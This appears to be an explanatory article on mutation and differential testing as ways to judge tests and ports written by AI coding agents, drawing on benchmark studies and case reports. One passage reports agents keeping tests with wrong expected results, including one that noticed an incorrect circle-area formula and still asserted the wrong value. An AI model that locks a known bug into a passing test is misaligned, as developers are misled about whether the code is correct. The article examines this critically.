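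The agent's two tests kill three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. Both surviving mutants give the wrong result at 50, so the developer can see that a test at 50 is missing. Adding it raises the score to 100%.

The 60% depends on how the developer counts mutants. If totals are whole numbers, `total > 50` and `total >= 51` always give the same fee. They are *duplicates*, and counting them once raises the score to three out of four, or 75%. The tool might also have produced `total > 49`, which is equivalent to the original for whole numbers. If the developer doesn't notice this and counts it, even the improved suite scores only five out of six, and no further test can raise that. If totals could include cents, the duplicates would give different fees at 50.50, and `total > 49` would no longer be equivalent to the original.

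A score of 100% also depends on which mutants the tool made. If it had changed 50 to 49 instead of to 51, the mutant would have survived all three tests, because it gives a wrong result only when the total is 49.

### Full coverage without detection

The agent's two original tests execute every line and both branches of the function, so a coverage tool reports 100%. Coverage would still be 100% if the agent deleted the assertions and only called the function. Without assertions, the tests would fail only if the function crashed, and none of the five mutants crashes.

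| What the tests check | Branch coverage | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, for totals of 100 and 10 | 100% | 0 of 5 |
| That the fee is either 0 or 5, for 100 and 10 | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| The exact fee, for 100 and 10 | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| The exact fee, for 100, 10 and 50 | 100% | 5 of 5 |

A test that checks only that the fee is 0 or 5 kills the mutants that charge 1 or 6. It misses the mutant that reverses the comparison, which charges 5 for large orders and nothing for small ones.

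### Why small faults might be enough

Real mistakes are often bigger than a changed symbol. The case for testing with small faults rests on two assumptions from the 1970s. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs. The second, which *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) calls the *coupling effect*, is that tests which uncover simple errors also tend to uncover much more complex ones.

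Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, turn the first assumption into a proof. Let f be the behaviour that people want, P the program, Φ the set of programs close to P, and D the set of test inputs. Suppose that:

- either P computes f, or some program in Φ does (the programmer was competent)
- P(x) = f(x) for every x in D (the program passes its tests)
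- every program Q in Φ is either equivalent to P or gives a different output from P for some x in D (the tests kill every non-equivalent mutant)

Suppose P is wrong. Then some Q in Φ computes f, and Q is not equivalent to P, so the tests include an x for which Q(x) ≠ P(x). But Q(x) = f(x) because Q is correct, and P(x) = f(x) because P passes its tests. This is a contradiction, so P is correct.

Φ contains far too many programs to test, so tools use only those that differ from P by one simple change. The coupling effect is the assumption that this is enough. Budd and colleagues studied it for decision tables, which are simple programs that look up which actions to take for each combination of yes-or-no conditions. They proved it for tables in which no two rules lead to the same actions, and found a counterexample without that restriction. Eight test inputs killed every non-equivalent mutant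 of one table, but another table gave the same results for all eight and a different result for a ninth. For ordinary software, the coupling effect is a hypothesis that researchers have to test by experiment.

The assumption about competent programmers can also fail for agents, even when each line of their code is sensible. If the agent wrote `shipping_fee` but never connected it to the checkout page, the shop's program is incomplete, and no mutant of the function will reveal that.

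### A perfect score for the wrong rule

The most important limit is that the proof requires P(x) = f(x), where f is what people want, while a test compares P(x) with what its author *thought* people wanted. For example, the agent that misread the rule as "more than 50" wrote matching tests for totals of 50 and 51. If a tool changes the comparison, the limit or either fee in that agent's code, as in the five mutants above, those tests kill every mutant. The score is 100%, but the shop still overcharges customers whose orders come to exactly 50.

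One mutant replaces `total > 50` with the correct rule, `total >= 50`. The test for a total of 50 fails on this mutant, so the tool counts the correct program as a fault that the tests caught.

Mutation testing can't use a better test either, because it starts from a suite that passes, and a test that expects free shipping at 50 fails on the agent's code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) point out in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* that this requirement excludes the tests that expose a bug already in the code. In their example, a model wrote a test asserting the right result when it saw the correct version of a Java function, but the wrong result when it saw a faulty version. Each test would pass on the version it was written from and could kill mutants of that version.

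A high mutation score is evidence that the tests would fail if the program's current behaviour changed. That is a good reason to trust the suite during later edits, but someone still has to check whether the current behaviour is correct.

Mutation testing does expose one kind of circular test, in which the test takes its input from the code it should be checking. Suppose the shop's code stores the limit in a constant, `FREE_FROM = 50`, and a test asserts that `shipping_fee(FREE_FROM)` is 0. When a mutant changes the constant to 51, the test also uses 51 and still passes. The developer can then find the circular test by checking why the mutant survived.

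Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found tests like this in an air traffic control simulator. One checked the width of the racetrack-shaped loop that waiting aircraft fly. A mutant lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the loop 24% narrower. The test allowed a deviation of only 6%, but it still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function, at the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the expected width from published flight procedures instead, the tests killed 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program. The measurements all come from one system by one author, so they don't show how common the problem is.

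### Reducing the cost

The tests have to run again for every mutant. If a suite takes three minutes and a tool generates 2,000 mutants, running the whole suite on all of them takes 100 hours.

Google had about two billion lines of code when *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) described its approach, far too many to mutate them all. Its tool mutates only the lines that a developer has just changed. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) reports that the tool also makes at most one mutant per line and skips lines that no test executes, since the coverage report already identifies those. The developer and reviewers see the mutants that no test caught as comments during code review.

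Even then, developers at first considered 85% of the reported mutants unproductive. For example, one mutant changed the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. The list grows as needed, so the program's results stay the same and nobody would want a test for the difference. Google used this feedback to stop mutating uninteresting lines, which it calls "arid". The evaluation covered 760,000 code changes and almost 17 million mutants, about 2 million of which the tool showed to developers.

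*Sentinel* (2021) explains that Google does not use mutation scores to judge its tests, because a score is meant to be calculated from the full set of mutants and Google's tool makes only a small selection. This approach suits someone reviewing an agent's patch, who mainly needs to know which faults in the new lines the tests would miss. But using a small selection also makes it hard to compare patches.

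### More realistic faults

Rules that swap symbols don't produce many of the mistakes that programmers make, but language models can. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called SMART, which searches 130,000 past bugs for ones in similar code and gives them to a model as examples. In one case, the model produced such a mistake by replacing a call that counts a dataset's rows with one that counts its columns.

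SMART, which uses language models to generate mutants, was tested on 1,991 real Java bugs. For 92.61% of the bugs on average, the tests that expose the bug also killed one of SMART's mutants, compared with 57.86% for an earlier method based on language models. These percentages measure how realistic the mutants are, not the share of bugs that a team would find by using SMART.

It is also a generous measure, because one suitable mutant per bug is enough. A stricter one compares F_m, the set of tests that fail on a mutant, with F_b, the set that fail on the real bug:

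similarity = |F_m ∩ F_b| / √(|F_m| × |F_b|)

If two tests fail on the mutant and two fail on the bug, with one test in common, the similarity is 0.5. The average was 0.38 for SMART and 0.26 for the earlier method, so a typical mutant still behaves quite differently from the bug it imitates.

A model can also read the existing tests and look for faults they would miss. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave five models a short programming problem, its correct solution and its basic tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. They ran a much larger set of tests to confirm that the bug was real. On the HumanEval benchmark, 87.7% of the attempts produced a confirmed bug that the basic tests missed. The rate fell to 12.2% when the models couldn't see the tests, and it was 4.4% for mutmut, a tool that uses fixed rules. The programs were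 short functions, and mutants designed to survive can't give a fair mutation score. But a developer looking for gaps in an agent's tests finds many more gaps per mutant with this method.

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extends this by having two agents compete. One writes mutants that the current tests miss, and the other writes tests to kill them. On real Java bugs, the resulting tests had a fault detection rate 8.56% higher than that of the best earlier method based on language models. The agents assume the program they receive has no bugs, so they can't correct a misread requirement.

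Meta uses model-written mutants to protect against particular kinds of mistake. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's tool, the Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH), and its use to look for privacy faults. ACH gives a model a description of the concern, an earlier bug of that kind, and a piece of code with its tests, and the model writes a version of the code with a similar bug. ACH keeps this mutant only if it compiles and the existing tests miss the bug. It then uses another prompt to generate a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

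Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) in apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and it produced 571 new tests. Of these, 277 didn't execute any additional lines, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have thrown them away, even though each caught a fault that every existing test had missed. Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for relevance, they judged only 36% to be related to privacy, but they often accepted others for covering an awkward case or untested code.

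### Equivalent mutants

No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave the same. Budd and colleagues show that, as a result, no automatic method can always generate tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant. If one could, anyone could decide whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program by running those tests on it and checking whether any failed.

The share of mutants that are equivalent depends on how the mutants are made. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 4% to 39%. Wang and colleagues consider the share negligible and leave it out of their score. Foster and colleagues checked 381 of ACH's mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent.

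Models can identify many equivalent mutants. Shu and colleagues trained small code models on pairs of programs that people had already labelled as equivalent or different. Their best model for Java had a macro-F1 of 86.58%. Its published scores imply that it found 160 of 249 equivalent mutants and wrongly flagged 9 of 1,401 others. A developer could discard the mutants it flags with little risk, but would still have to deal with about a third of the equivalent ones. The model might also do worse on unfamiliar code, because its training and test examples came from the same 19 programs. General models that only received a prompt did much worse, but the best known of these was GPT-4, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

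ACH's detector, which prompts a model to judge whether two versions of a class always do the same thing, had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47. These rose to 0.95 and 0.96 after Foster and colleagues stripped out added comments and counted versions identical to the original as equivalent. Much of the improvement came from very easy cases. The model that wrote the mutants had often added a comment announcing a bug without changing any code, and the detector had treated the comment as evidence of a real change.

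Meta's engineers don't have to deal with equivalent mutants, because they review tests instead of mutants. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that each of ACH's tests comes with a mutant that it kills, and a mutant that a test can kill isn't equivalent. Equivalent mutants only waste computing time. This approach works for producing new tests, but calculating a mutation score still requires knowing how many surviving mutants are equivalent.

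### Do higher scores mean more bugs found?

Researchers disagree about how well a test suite's mutation score predicts whether it will detect real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises some of the favourable evidence. In one line of work, carefully selected mutants were a good indicator of whether a suite would detect real faults. In another study, suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even when the researchers controlled for coverage.

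The main objection to mutation scores is that they may only reflect the number of tests, since a larger suite usually kills more mutants and also finds more bugs. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier study by Papadakis and others found that the correlation between mutation score and bugs found largely disappeared when they compared suites of the same size. That study used tests written by people and tests generated by an older automatic tool.

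Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 11 language models, which wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a bug. For this comparison, the models saw the corrected code. A suite detected the bug if one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one. Across models, the average mutation score correlated strongly with the share of bugs detected (0.863, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). When every suite had ten tests, the correlation was still 0.833, so suite size doesn't explain the result.

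Among suites by the same model, however, the correlation was weak, at less than 0.4. If one agent has written two test suites, the one with the higher score won't reliably find more bugs. The result across models is also less secure because it rests on 13 data points (some models ran in two modes). It also depends on the formula used. When Zhao and colleagues counted only mutants in code that the tests executed, the correlation fell to 0.493 and was no longer statistically significant.

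Branch coverage predicted bug detection across models just as well, with a correlation of 0.861. This is consistent with the shipping example, because coverage can distinguish a model whose tests leave much of the code unexecuted from one whose tests reach nearly all of it, but not between suites that all reach 100%. A surviving mutant such as `total > 50` still shows a fault that the tests would miss, however well the overall score predicts bug detection.

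## What mutation has shown about tests of agents' code

Researchers have planted faults in working code to measure how many faults agents' tests catch. The published results can all be true even though they seem to conflict, because the agents had different tasks and the researchers planted different faults. *SWE Atlas* describes agents' tests as broad but with weak assertions. Another study found that agents' tests usually caught more of the planted faults than the tests people had written for the same projects, while a third found that they caught fewer than a benchmark's held-out tests.

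### Tests that pass on an empty function

*SWE Atlas* includes 90 tasks in which an agent writes tests for existing code. The benchmark first runs the agent's tests on the working code, where they should pass. It then replaces the body of the function under test with a *stub*, a placeholder that does nothing or returns a fixed value, and runs the tests again to check that they fail.

One task concerns a function that processes mail in paperless-ngx, an open-source document manager. The stub reduces the function to `return 0`. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages that had already been seen, so it had nothing to do. The test asserted that the result and a call counter were both 0 and that the mailbox still held two messages. A function that does nothing also meets these conditions, so the stub passed. The reference tests gave the function work to do. One required it to delete two of three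 messages, and the stub failed because all three were still there.

A recurring pattern when top models failed the check was that agents tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should leave unchanged or must never do. A suite that fails on an empty function may still miss a subtler fault, such as `>` in place of `>=`. *SWE Atlas* therefore also has a model compare the tests with a list of required cases, and every model evaluated did worse on this comparison than on the stub check. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in Codex, met all the requirements in 44% of its attempts.

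Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, also used stubs, but tested newer agents and counted individual tests. When they replaced every function body, 8% to 14% of an agent's tests still passed on average, depending on the agent. 11% of the tests written by people also passed, so agents aren't unusual in writing tests like these. The check was also more lenient because the stub returned `None` in Python. The paperless-ngx test expected 0, so it would have failed with this stub.

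### Agents' suites and people's suites

The main comparison by Pasternak and colleagues used small faults. They collected 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, removed the tests, and asked three agents to write new suites: Claude Code with Opus 5, Cursor with Grok 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. They then measured the share of mutants each suite killed, using up to 120 mutants per project.

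| Lines of code in the project | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The agents did much better than people on small projects, but their lead was smaller on larger projects. Among the largest projects, Codex did about as well as people. Many commercial programs are far larger than 10,000 lines, and Pasternak and colleagues note that companies' test suites are often more mature than the ones they measured.

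They attribute much of the agents' advantage to the number of tests. On small projects, Claude Code wrote 152 tests on average and people wrote 37. But volume can't explain Codex's result, because it killed 84% of the mutants with only 32 tests and about as many lines of test code as people had written.

The instructions probably helped. The prompt called for tests of edge cases and error paths, and required every assertion to fail if the behaviour changed, which is close to asking for tests that kill mutants. The projects' own developers had no such instruction and may have tested only what worried them.

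Agents did worse when they had to translate existing tests into another language. For 50 of the C++ projects, the researchers supplied a Rust version of the code and asked agents to translate the tests. In 55% of the projects, the translated suite killed a smaller share of mutants than the original. The comparison is inexact because the two suites were run on mutants in different languages. The result still matters when an agent ports a program, because the translated tests may be the main evidence that the port works.

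### Tests that agents add to a bug fix

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* measured tests that agents had added while fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked for quality. The benchmark grades the fix with held-out tests and ignores any tests the agent writes. The researchers planted 1,962 mutants in the code that agents had changed, across 271 tasks.

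| Tests | Mutants killed |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's held-out tests | 77.1% |
| Everything in the agent's edited test files | 79.7% |

The last row combines the agent's tests with the older tests around them, which is the set a developer would have after accepting the patch. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the held-out tests, so the two sets performed about equally well.

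The agents' new or strengthened tests also killed more than a fifth of the mutants that the held-out tests missed (102 mutants, or 5.2% of the total). Older tests in the same files may have killed some of these too.

When agents tested their own code, their tests killed 73% of the mutants in code that the fix needed, but only 31% in code that the researchers could remove without failing a held-out test. Reviewers should therefore be more wary of the parts of a patch that go beyond the request.

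Every patch in this study had already passed the held-out tests, so the 68.1% doesn't include agents that misunderstood the bug. Those agents may have written worse tests.

### Why the results differ

| | *SWE Atlas* | Pasternak and colleagues | *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Test a described behaviour | Write a whole project's suite | Fix a bug |
| Instructions about tests | Deliberately brief | Detailed, with a demand for strong assertions | None that affected the grade |
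| Planted fault | An emptied function | Small changes across the project | Small changes in the agent's own patch |
| Comparison | A list of required cases | The project's existing tests | Held-out tests for the same bug |

The apparent conflict comes mostly from what the agents' tests were compared with. A project's existing suite has to cover thousands of lines, many of which nobody has examined closely for years. The held-out tests in SWE-bench Verified include tests that developers wrote for one particular fix, and the mutants were in the code for that fix. Agents' tests can therefore easily do better than an existing suite and still do worse than the held-out tests.

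The percentages also measure different things. *SWE Atlas* grades each task pass or fail, so an agent can fail a task by missing one case. A mutation score gives partial credit, so a suite can reach 84% with several important cases missing. Together, the studies suggest that an agent's tests will catch most accidental changes to the code, especially in a small project, but that a developer can't assume they cover a particular case without checking.

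### A test that protects a known mistake

As with the misread shipping rule, tests can get a high mutation score even when their expected results are wrong. Pasternak and colleagues examined the logs of 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests and found that in 11.1% of them the agent kept a test with a faulty or weakened expected result.

In one run, an agent testing a geometry library noticed that the code calculated a circle's area as 2πr² instead of πr². Its final test still required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, though the correct area is 4π. The prompt had forbidden changes to the code and required every test to pass, so the agent could not fix the formula or test for the correct area, but it could have left the area untested.

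Better instructions raised the agent's average mutation score on 41 projects slightly, from 70.0% to 73.6%. The researchers told the agent to take expected results from an explicit requirement or an independent calculation, to read all the source files, and to measure coverage. They ran the new prompt only once per project, so part of the difference could be chance.

### Using wrong patches to test a benchmark

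Held-out tests also miss faults. In the study of bug fixes, they missed 22.9% of the mutants, though some of those may have been equivalent to the original code. A benchmark whose tests miss faults will accept wrong patches and overstate what agents can do. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the size of this overstatement in *SWE-ABS*.

One task in SWE-bench Verified is to change how Django, the web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password must be passed as text. The developers' own fix, the *reference patch*, converts it to text first, but 25 agents' patches do not. All 25 passed because the benchmark's test used a password that was already text.

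To find gaps like this, Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen each task's tests in six steps:

1. The model reads the bug report, the reference patch and its tests, and writes more tests, including unusual cases.
2. It loosens any new test that depends on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. The reference patch must still pass.
3. A program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class. The model adds tests for any of those lines that the new tests don't execute.
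4. The model writes up to two plausible but wrong patches, which must pass the original tests.
5. Models judge whether each of these patches is relevant to the bug and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch.
6. If a patch judged wrong passes the enlarged suite, the model writes a test that rejects it. If a patch judged equivalent fails, the model loosens the tests responsible.

In one task, a wrong patch from step 4 exposed a gap in the original tests. The task concerned a data format in which "NO", in any mix of upper and lower case, marks a missing value. The model's patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the tests tried only the first two spellings.

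Yu and colleagues then ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place, and the new leader scored 65.40%. These agents are now old, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about what current agents can do.

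Asking a model for more tests, without using mutants, lowered the agents' scores by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Adding the coverage step increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding the wrong patches increased it to 14.6. Someone with a weak test suite would therefore get most of the benefit from the simplest step, though the wrong patches exposed gaps that the other steps had missed.

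A harder benchmark isn't necessarily better tested. The best agent solved only 45.89% of the full SWE-bench Pro, yet the same method lowered scores on 150 of its tasks by an average of 16.5 points.

### How many of the rejected patches were wrong

The 19.78% figure depends on the stronger tests being fair. Yu and colleagues used a majority vote of three model judgements to decide whether each mutant was equivalent to the reference patch. The results had 98% agreement with human labels on 100 randomly chosen mutants.

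That is reassuring, but with 100 examples, the error rate could still be as high as about 7%. Some of the judgements were also very easy. In one example, the fault described in the model's output was only a missing comment.

More importantly, the 98% was measured on mutants, while the headline result is about agents' patches. A test can reject every wrong mutant and still reject a valid patch that solves the problem in an unexpected way. The researchers inspected the strengthened tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests that required behaviour specific to the reference patch. They corrected these by hand before calculating the main results. Excluding those tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original 11,041.

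The reference patch is also an imperfect standard. If a patch differs from it in a situation that the bug report doesn't mention, it is unclear whether the patch is wrong. The Django case may be an example. In Yu and colleagues' summary, the request was to pass the password in a particular way, with no mention of passwords stored as numbers. Some maintainers would reject a patch that failed on those, while others might never have considered them. It is reasonable to conclude that roughly 15% to 20% of the accepted patches had a fault that the original tests missed, with some disagreement over what counts as a fault.

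### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In early 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. According to *SWE Atlas*, the reason was *contamination*, the risk that a model has seen the tasks or their solutions during training. The tasks come from public projects, so the reference patches are available online. Anthropic continued to report results for Claude Opus 4.7, but its headline scores excluded tasks that the model seemed to have memorised.

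Stronger tests don't solve contamination, because a model that reproduces the reference patch from memory will pass any test that the reference patch passes. A high score on SWE-bench Verified can therefore be misleading even if every accepted patch is correct.

### Giving surviving mutants back to a model

Mutants can also help an agent improve its own tests. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) tested a loop in which one model writes a test suite, a tool finds the mutants that survive it, and a second model, the critic, writes tests to kill those mutants. The critic sees exactly what each mutant changed. The loop discards any test that fails on the original code, and it stops after four rounds or after two in a row that kill no new mutants.

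Otterson preregistered the main experiment, publishing the plan before running it. The experiment used one module from each of four Python projects. For each module, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five separate starting suites. Otterson froze each suite before the critic started, so that luck in the first draft couldn't affect the comparison. The critic, also Claude Sonnet 5, killed an average of 78% of the mutants that had survived the starting suite.

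Four modules are a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 94%. Module averages ranged from 50% to 99%. In the module with the lowest average, the critic killed five of the ten survivors every time. The other five were not equivalent mutants, because GPT-5.6 Terra killed all ten in four of five attempts when it served as the critic.

The 78% was measured on the same mutants the critic had been shown, much as if an agent were graded only on visible tests, so it doesn't show whether the new tests would catch other faults or real bugs. The experiment also compared the critic only with doing no further work, so some of the improvement might have come from asking the model for more tests. Still, all 20 runs with the Claude critic cost only about $11 in total, and a developer can check each new test by running it on the mutant it is supposed to kill.

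### A false result from a cut-off reply

Otterson had started with a different experiment, which compared critics from two companies. In the first analysis, the GPT critic killed every mutant that the Claude critic killed, plus 217 more. The calculated probability of such a lopsided result was about 10⁻⁶⁵ if the two critics were equally good.

A fault in the harness caused this. It cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), rejected the incomplete test files and recorded no kills. GPT's replies were much shorter and had no such limit. Nothing crashed, and the logged reasons for the rejections seemed unrelated. The automatic checks missed the problem, which was found only during a critical review of the finished analysis, when the reviewer asked why those rounds had failed.

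After the correction, a gap of 32 mutants in one module disappeared. Another module had accounted for 185 of the 217, but Otterson excluded it because it never completed a valid rerun. In the corrected comparison, GPT killed five mutants that the other critic missed, and the other critic killed none that GPT missed. The difference was not significant under the preregistered rule (p = 0.0625).

In the later experiment, which used frozen starting suites, the GPT critic again did better, by an average of 18 percentage points. The harness could now detect cut-off replies, and it recorded three more, even though the token limit had been raised to 32,000. In one run, one of the Claude critic's rounds failed because of a formatting error and another because of the token limit, and the critic killed no mutants. That run accounts for 39 of the 66 extra mutants that the GPT critic killed. The result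 fairly compares the two models as a developer would have used them with this harness, but it is much weaker evidence that one of them writes better tests.

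## Differential testing: comparing two versions of a program

A surviving mutant shows a developer which input to test, but someone still has to supply the correct output. *Differential testing* takes the expected output from another version of the program. The tester runs both versions on the same inputs and examines every difference in output.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer company DIGITAL used differential testing on compilers, which translate source code into a form that a computer can run. Working out by hand what a long random program should print is slow and tedious. Testers can avoid this by compiling the program with several compilers for the same language and running each compiled version. If one version prints something different from the others, there may be a bug.

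### The parts of a comparison

A differential test needs an input generator, at least two programs, a rule for comparing their outputs, and a way to judge each difference.

The generator largely determines what the test can find. McKeeman's team generated C programs at seven levels of quality. At the lowest level, the input was random characters, and the compilers rarely got past their first stage, which splits text into words and symbols. By the fifth level, most programs compiled and ran, but many stopped because they divided by zero. At the top level, the generator started from a partly written program that printed its variables at the end, so the team could see when two compilers produced different values.

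The comparison rule has to ignore differences that don't matter. The team wasn't interested in small rounding errors, so the test programs printed only a few significant digits of each decimal number.

Even then, a difference may not be a bug, because the C standard leaves some behaviour to the compiler. When outputs differed, the team's system regenerated the program with a check around each arithmetic operation, and discarded the case if the program broke the rules of C. It also shortened each test by deleting a statement or simplifying a constant, rerunning the test, and keeping the change if the problem remained. This typically cut a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, and often took 10,000 or more compilations.

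Differential testing exposed new bugs every day, most of them in the compilers that DIGITAL was using for comparison. Several compilers crashed on `1 ? 1 : 1/0`, which should give 1 because the division never runs. Developers disliked the steady supply of new bugs, and McKeeman recommends the method mainly for software with few known bugs. The supply is less of a problem when agents can fix the bugs, though someone still has to decide which differences are bugs.

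### How random inputs miss a boundary

Suppose the shop already has a correct shipping function, and an agent that was only meant to tidy it changes "50 or more" to "more than 50". A developer can compare the two versions directly:

```python
def old_fee(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5

def new_fee(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5

for total in range(101):
    if old_fee(total) != new_fee(total):
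        print(total, old_fee(total), new_fee(total))
```

The loop tries every total from 0 to 100 and prints one line, "50 0 5". At a total of 50, the old fee was 0 and the new fee is 5.

Random inputs are much less reliable here. Each draw from the 101 totals has a 100/101 chance of missing 50, so the chance that 100 independent draws all miss it is

(100/101)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Getting that below 1% takes 463 draws, more than four times as many as trying every total once.

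Testing 49, 50 and 51 finds it immediately. The tester doesn't need to know the right fee at 50, only that the fee changes near there, which the tester can learn from the number 50 in the code.

Trying all 101 totals shows whether the functions agree on that range, but most programs have far too many inputs to try them all. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that no other method can determine whether two programs agree for every pair of programs. The same limit applies to identifying equivalent mutants. If an agent reports that it "compared both versions and found no differences", the strength of that evidence therefore depends on which inputs it tried.

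### Choosing a program to compare with

The choice of reference determines which mistakes the comparison can find.

| Program to compare with | When it is useful | Mistakes the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The old version | Tidying code or moving it to another language | Those already in the old version |
| A trusted patch | Grading an agent on a bug that people have fixed | Those in the trusted patch |
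| A separately written program | New code with no earlier version | Those that both authors made |

The old version of a program is usually the easiest one to get for comparison. Google compares new versions with old ones because ordinary test cases don't scale well enough to cover its code, according to Gulzar, Zhu and Han in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*.

An old version can also help to check a deliberate change, if the developer first writes down where the outputs should differ. Suppose the shop used to charge 5 for shipping on every order and now wants free shipping from 50. Over whole-number totals from 0 to 100, the fee should change for the 51 totals from 50 upwards and stay the same for the other 50. If an agent writes `total > 50`, the comparison shows only 50 changes, because an order of exactly 50 is still charged for shipping.

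### Checking a port against the original

A *port* is a translation of a program into another programming language. Differential testing suits ports well because the original program is still available to run.

*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes porting part of the Ladybird web browser from C++ to Rust. Kling used hundreds of small prompts to direct Claude Code and Codex, which produced about 25,000 lines of code in two weeks. The ported code reads JavaScript, builds a syntax tree (a structured representation of the program), and turns the tree into bytecode, the instructions that the browser's JavaScript engine executes. Kling required both versions to produce identical output, byte for byte. The trees and bytecode matched, and none of the 65,359 tests in two suites revealed a fault that the old version didn't have. Kling also browsed the web with both versions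 running in step, which tested them on JavaScript that no test author had chosen.

Under such a strict rule, every difference has to be fixed, so nobody has to judge which ones matter. But the new code also has to copy incidental choices, such as how the C++ version assigns registers. Kling acknowledges that the result is not natural Rust and plans to simplify it once the C++ version can be removed.

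Comparing the intermediate steps also catches faults that don't show in the final output. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes an agent-made port of CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, to the proof language Lean. The port has its own proof, but this doesn't establish that the port behaves like the original. The developers therefore compared the two compilers' internal versions of 18,807 programs after each of nine stages, with optimisation on, and found no differences. If they had compared only what the compiled programs printed, they could have missed a mistranslated optimisation that fails to make some improvements, because the compiled program would be slower but still correct.

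Passing the original program's test suite is weaker evidence that a port behaves the same way. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude agents ported Bun, a JavaScript tool owned by Anthropic, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The whole suite passed on every platform before the merge, with more than a million assertions on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives figures. Sumner also confirmed that the tests had run, but 19 regressions surfaced after the merge.

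One difference between the versions affected UTF-16 text, which normally has an even number of bytes. When there was a leftover byte at the end, the old version ignored it and the new one crashed. A generator that produced UTF-16 text with random byte lengths would have exposed this within a few tries, since about half of the lengths would be odd.

Another regression appeared only in release builds, the versions that users receive. In Zig, a piece of code inside an assertion ran in every build. The equivalent Rust assertion is removed from release builds, along with the code inside it. A developer who compared only debug builds would have missed the regression. The agents had also copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, so both versions contained it. It was found only because another porting error lowered a limit and made it reachable.

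When there is no suitable test suite, a comparison of the old and new versions can take its place. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a port of an internal Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. A script ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions, and agents fixed the differences until all seven matched. Claude then wrote a broader set of tests and spent four nights running it and fixing what broke, so the seven scenarios had not been enough.

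Anthropic also advises confirming that the check fails on deliberately broken code. This applies the idea of mutation testing to the comparison itself. If a script runs the old program twice by mistake, it will never report a difference, and the port will look perfect.

Agents can sometimes prove that two versions of a program are equivalent instead of only testing them on sample inputs. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents wrote faster versions of Lean programs and proved them equivalent to the existing ones, succeeding for 156 of 189 reference programs. For software in other languages, the system first ports the program to Lean and checks the port by differential testing. The proof then covers every input for the two Lean versions, but the port is checked against the original program only on the inputs tested.

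### Comparing agents' patches with the developers' own

Benchmarks built from past bugs have a reference patch, so researchers can compare an agent's patch with it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) did this for three tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, which together had produced 877 patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

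Wang and colleagues began with a simpler check. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug, so the researchers ran all the other test files too, excluding flaky tests and tests of coding style. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. One of these changed how Django encodes session data in a way that its existing decoding function couldn't handle.

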